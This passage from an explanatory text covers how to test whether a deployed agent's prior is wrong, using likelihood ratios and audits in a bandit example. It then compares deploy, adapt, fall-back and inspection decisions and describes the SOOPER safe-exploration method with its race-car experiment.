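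Suppose the probability that a machine is good in the ten-pull example is 0.05 under the design prior and 0.5 under the alternative. Each good machine multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each bad one by 0.5/0.95 = 0.53. Four trials might go as follows.

| Machine tried | Result | Likelihood ratio so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | 0.53 |
| 2 | Good | 5.3 |
| 3 | Bad | 2.8 |
| 4 | Good | 27.7 |

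The designer can check the ratio after every machine and reject the design prior once the ratio reaches 20. If the design prior is correct, the ratio is a martingale, like the inverse weight in Liu and Li's proof, because each machine multiplies it on average by 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.526 = 1. Since the ratio starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 20 and causes a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however long the test runs. Repeating an ordinary 5% significance test after every machine would not keep the false-alarm rate within 5%.

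If p is really 0.5, the test rejects the design prior after about five trials on average, and within four trials in 69% of cases. The test works less well if the alternative is also wrong. If p is really 0.12, the results fit 0.05 better than 0.5, so the ratio tends to fall even though the design prior is wrong.

To avoid this, the designer can average the likelihood ratio over all values of p from 0 to 1, which preserves the limit on false alarms. After the four trials in the table, the averaged ratio is 14.8, so the test would continue. The test can detect p = 0.12, but only after roughly 150 trials. In this example, the errors that take longest to detect also cause the smallest loss per machine. The always-safe policy loses only 0.16 per machine at p = 0.12, compared with 2.25 at p = 0.5.

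### Policies that produce no evidence against their prior

The test needs trials of the risky arm, but the policy tuned to 0.05 never pulls that arm. Each safe pull pays 0.5 under both priors, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1. The designer therefore has to get evidence from another source.

One solution is an audit, in which the agent tries the risky arm first on a random sample of machines. The table shows the average results for different sample sizes if the agent otherwise plays safe until the test rejects 0.05.

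| Share of machines audited | Machines before rejection if p = 0.5 | Points lost before rejection | Cost per machine if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 490 | 1,100 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 49 | 99 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | 0.225 |

Thompson sampling produces some evidence without an audit. With a prior of 0.05, it tries the risky arm on about 40% of machines, so the test would need about 12 machines to reject that prior.

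Before deployment, a designer can estimate how much exploration it will take to find an error in the prior. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* gives a formula for the minimum exploration that a confidently wrong prior makes necessary in a dosing problem. The formula uses only the prior weight, the size of the dose steps and the required confidence in the result.

### Deciding whether to deploy, adapt, fall back or stop

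What to do after a test depends on both the result and how much each possible mistake would lose. Suppose a designer is about to deploy an agent at a site with 100 machines. The agent tries the risky arm once on every machine and then keeps the better arm. If the site is as expected, half the machines are good and half are bad, and the agent earns 7.25 per machine. If the site has changed, 30% of the machines are traps, and the rest are half good and half bad. Trying the risky arm on a trap ends all payments from that machine and adds a repair bill of 20.

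Let r be the probability that the site has changed. The designer has five options:

- Deploy the agent and leave it unchanged.
- Deploy it, but switch to the safe arm on all remaining machines after the first trap.
- Fall back on the safe arm from the start, which earns 5 per machine at either kind of site.
- Pay for an inspection that reveals the kind of site, then choose.
- Stop, which earns nothing.

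The table gives the expected total for each option, excluding inspection costs. In the last two columns, springing a trap permanently closes the whole site, at a total cost of 200.

| Option | One machine breaks, r = 0.2 | One machine breaks, r = 0.4 | Site closes, r = 0.2 | Site closes, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy unchanged | 562 | 398 | 543 | 362 |
| Deploy and adapt | 676 | 627 | 543 | 362 |
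| Fall back | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Inspect first | 680 | 635 | 680 | 635 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a failure breaks only one machine, adapting is nearly as good as knowing the answer in advance, so at r = 0.2 the inspection is worth only about four points. If a failure closes the site, the agent can't use what it learns from it, and the same inspection is worth about 137 points. In that case, the designer should deploy the agent without an inspection only if r is below about 0.25.

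Evidence too weak to reject the design prior can still change the decision. Suppose the designer assigns a probability of 0.1 to the site having changed, and maintenance records then produce a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of a change. This is far below the test's threshold of 20, but it raises that probability, r, to 0.4. If a failure would close the site, the designer should fall back or inspect. The test's threshold limits false alarms but does not reflect the harm from a missed error.

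Stopping is never best in the table, because the safe arm always earns something. If the safe arm instead had a probability s of damaging a machine and losing 20, it would earn 5(1 − s) − 20s on average. Stopping would then be better than falling back on it once s exceeded 0.2.

### Falling back before the limit is reached

In many problems, the agent can decide at each step whether to continue or fall back. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give a method for this called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy, trained on a simulator or on past data, and a limit on the expected total cost of an episode, where costs measure harm or danger. Later costs count less. Before each action that the learning agent proposes, SOOPER does the following:

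1. Add up the costs so far in the episode.
2. Estimate the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy, with an extra penalty where the model of the environment is uncertain.
3. If the total is below the limit, allow the action. Otherwise, use the cautious policy's action.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. It may take an action with an estimated future cost of 5, but not one with an estimated future cost of 7. (These costs are already discounted.) The estimate assumes that the cautious policy takes over after the proposed action, so SOOPER checks in advance that switching to that policy would keep the total cost within the limit. Switching only after a failure would be too late if the action was irreversible.

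SOOPER also encourages the agent to collect data. The agent plans in a learned model of the environment, where it receives a bonus for visiting situations the model is uncertain about. If the agent would trigger the fallback, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what the fallback would earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid the fallback where it can safely do better. As data reduce the model's uncertainty, SOOPER permits actions that it previously ruled out.

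Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy's expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that the average shortfall from the best safe policy tends to zero under their assumptions. The safety guarantee covers only expected total cost, so the policy can still enter dangerous states or have costly episodes.

The proof also requires the cautious policy to be safe under every model in an initial set, and the true environment to belong to that set. With a simulator, the designer can define the set by limiting how far reality may differ from the simulation. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer applies. In the site example, the pull that closes the site could appear safe under a model that left out traps.

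### From a simulator to a real car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER in simulation, on five control tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. They compared it with SAILR, another method for safe exploration, and with two standard methods for constrained problems, neither of which guarantees safety during learning. All four started from the same cautious policy. Only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on every task. On each task, its final performance was at least as good as that of any other method that stayed within the limit.

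The next experiment used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. The real car was harder to control because its steering and the motion-capture measurements were delayed. Over five runs with different random seeds, the car learned from its own driving and ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward, while its measured cost stayed within the limit.

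The improvement implies that using the simulator's policy unchanged would lose at least about half of the final reward. But a wrong model of the car was probably not the only cause. Wendl and colleagues had deliberately made the initial policy cautious, so it might have earned less than the optimum even with a perfect simulator. Separating the two causes would require training a policy for maximum reward in the simulator and running it on the car, which would risk the collisions that the cautious policy was meant to avoid.
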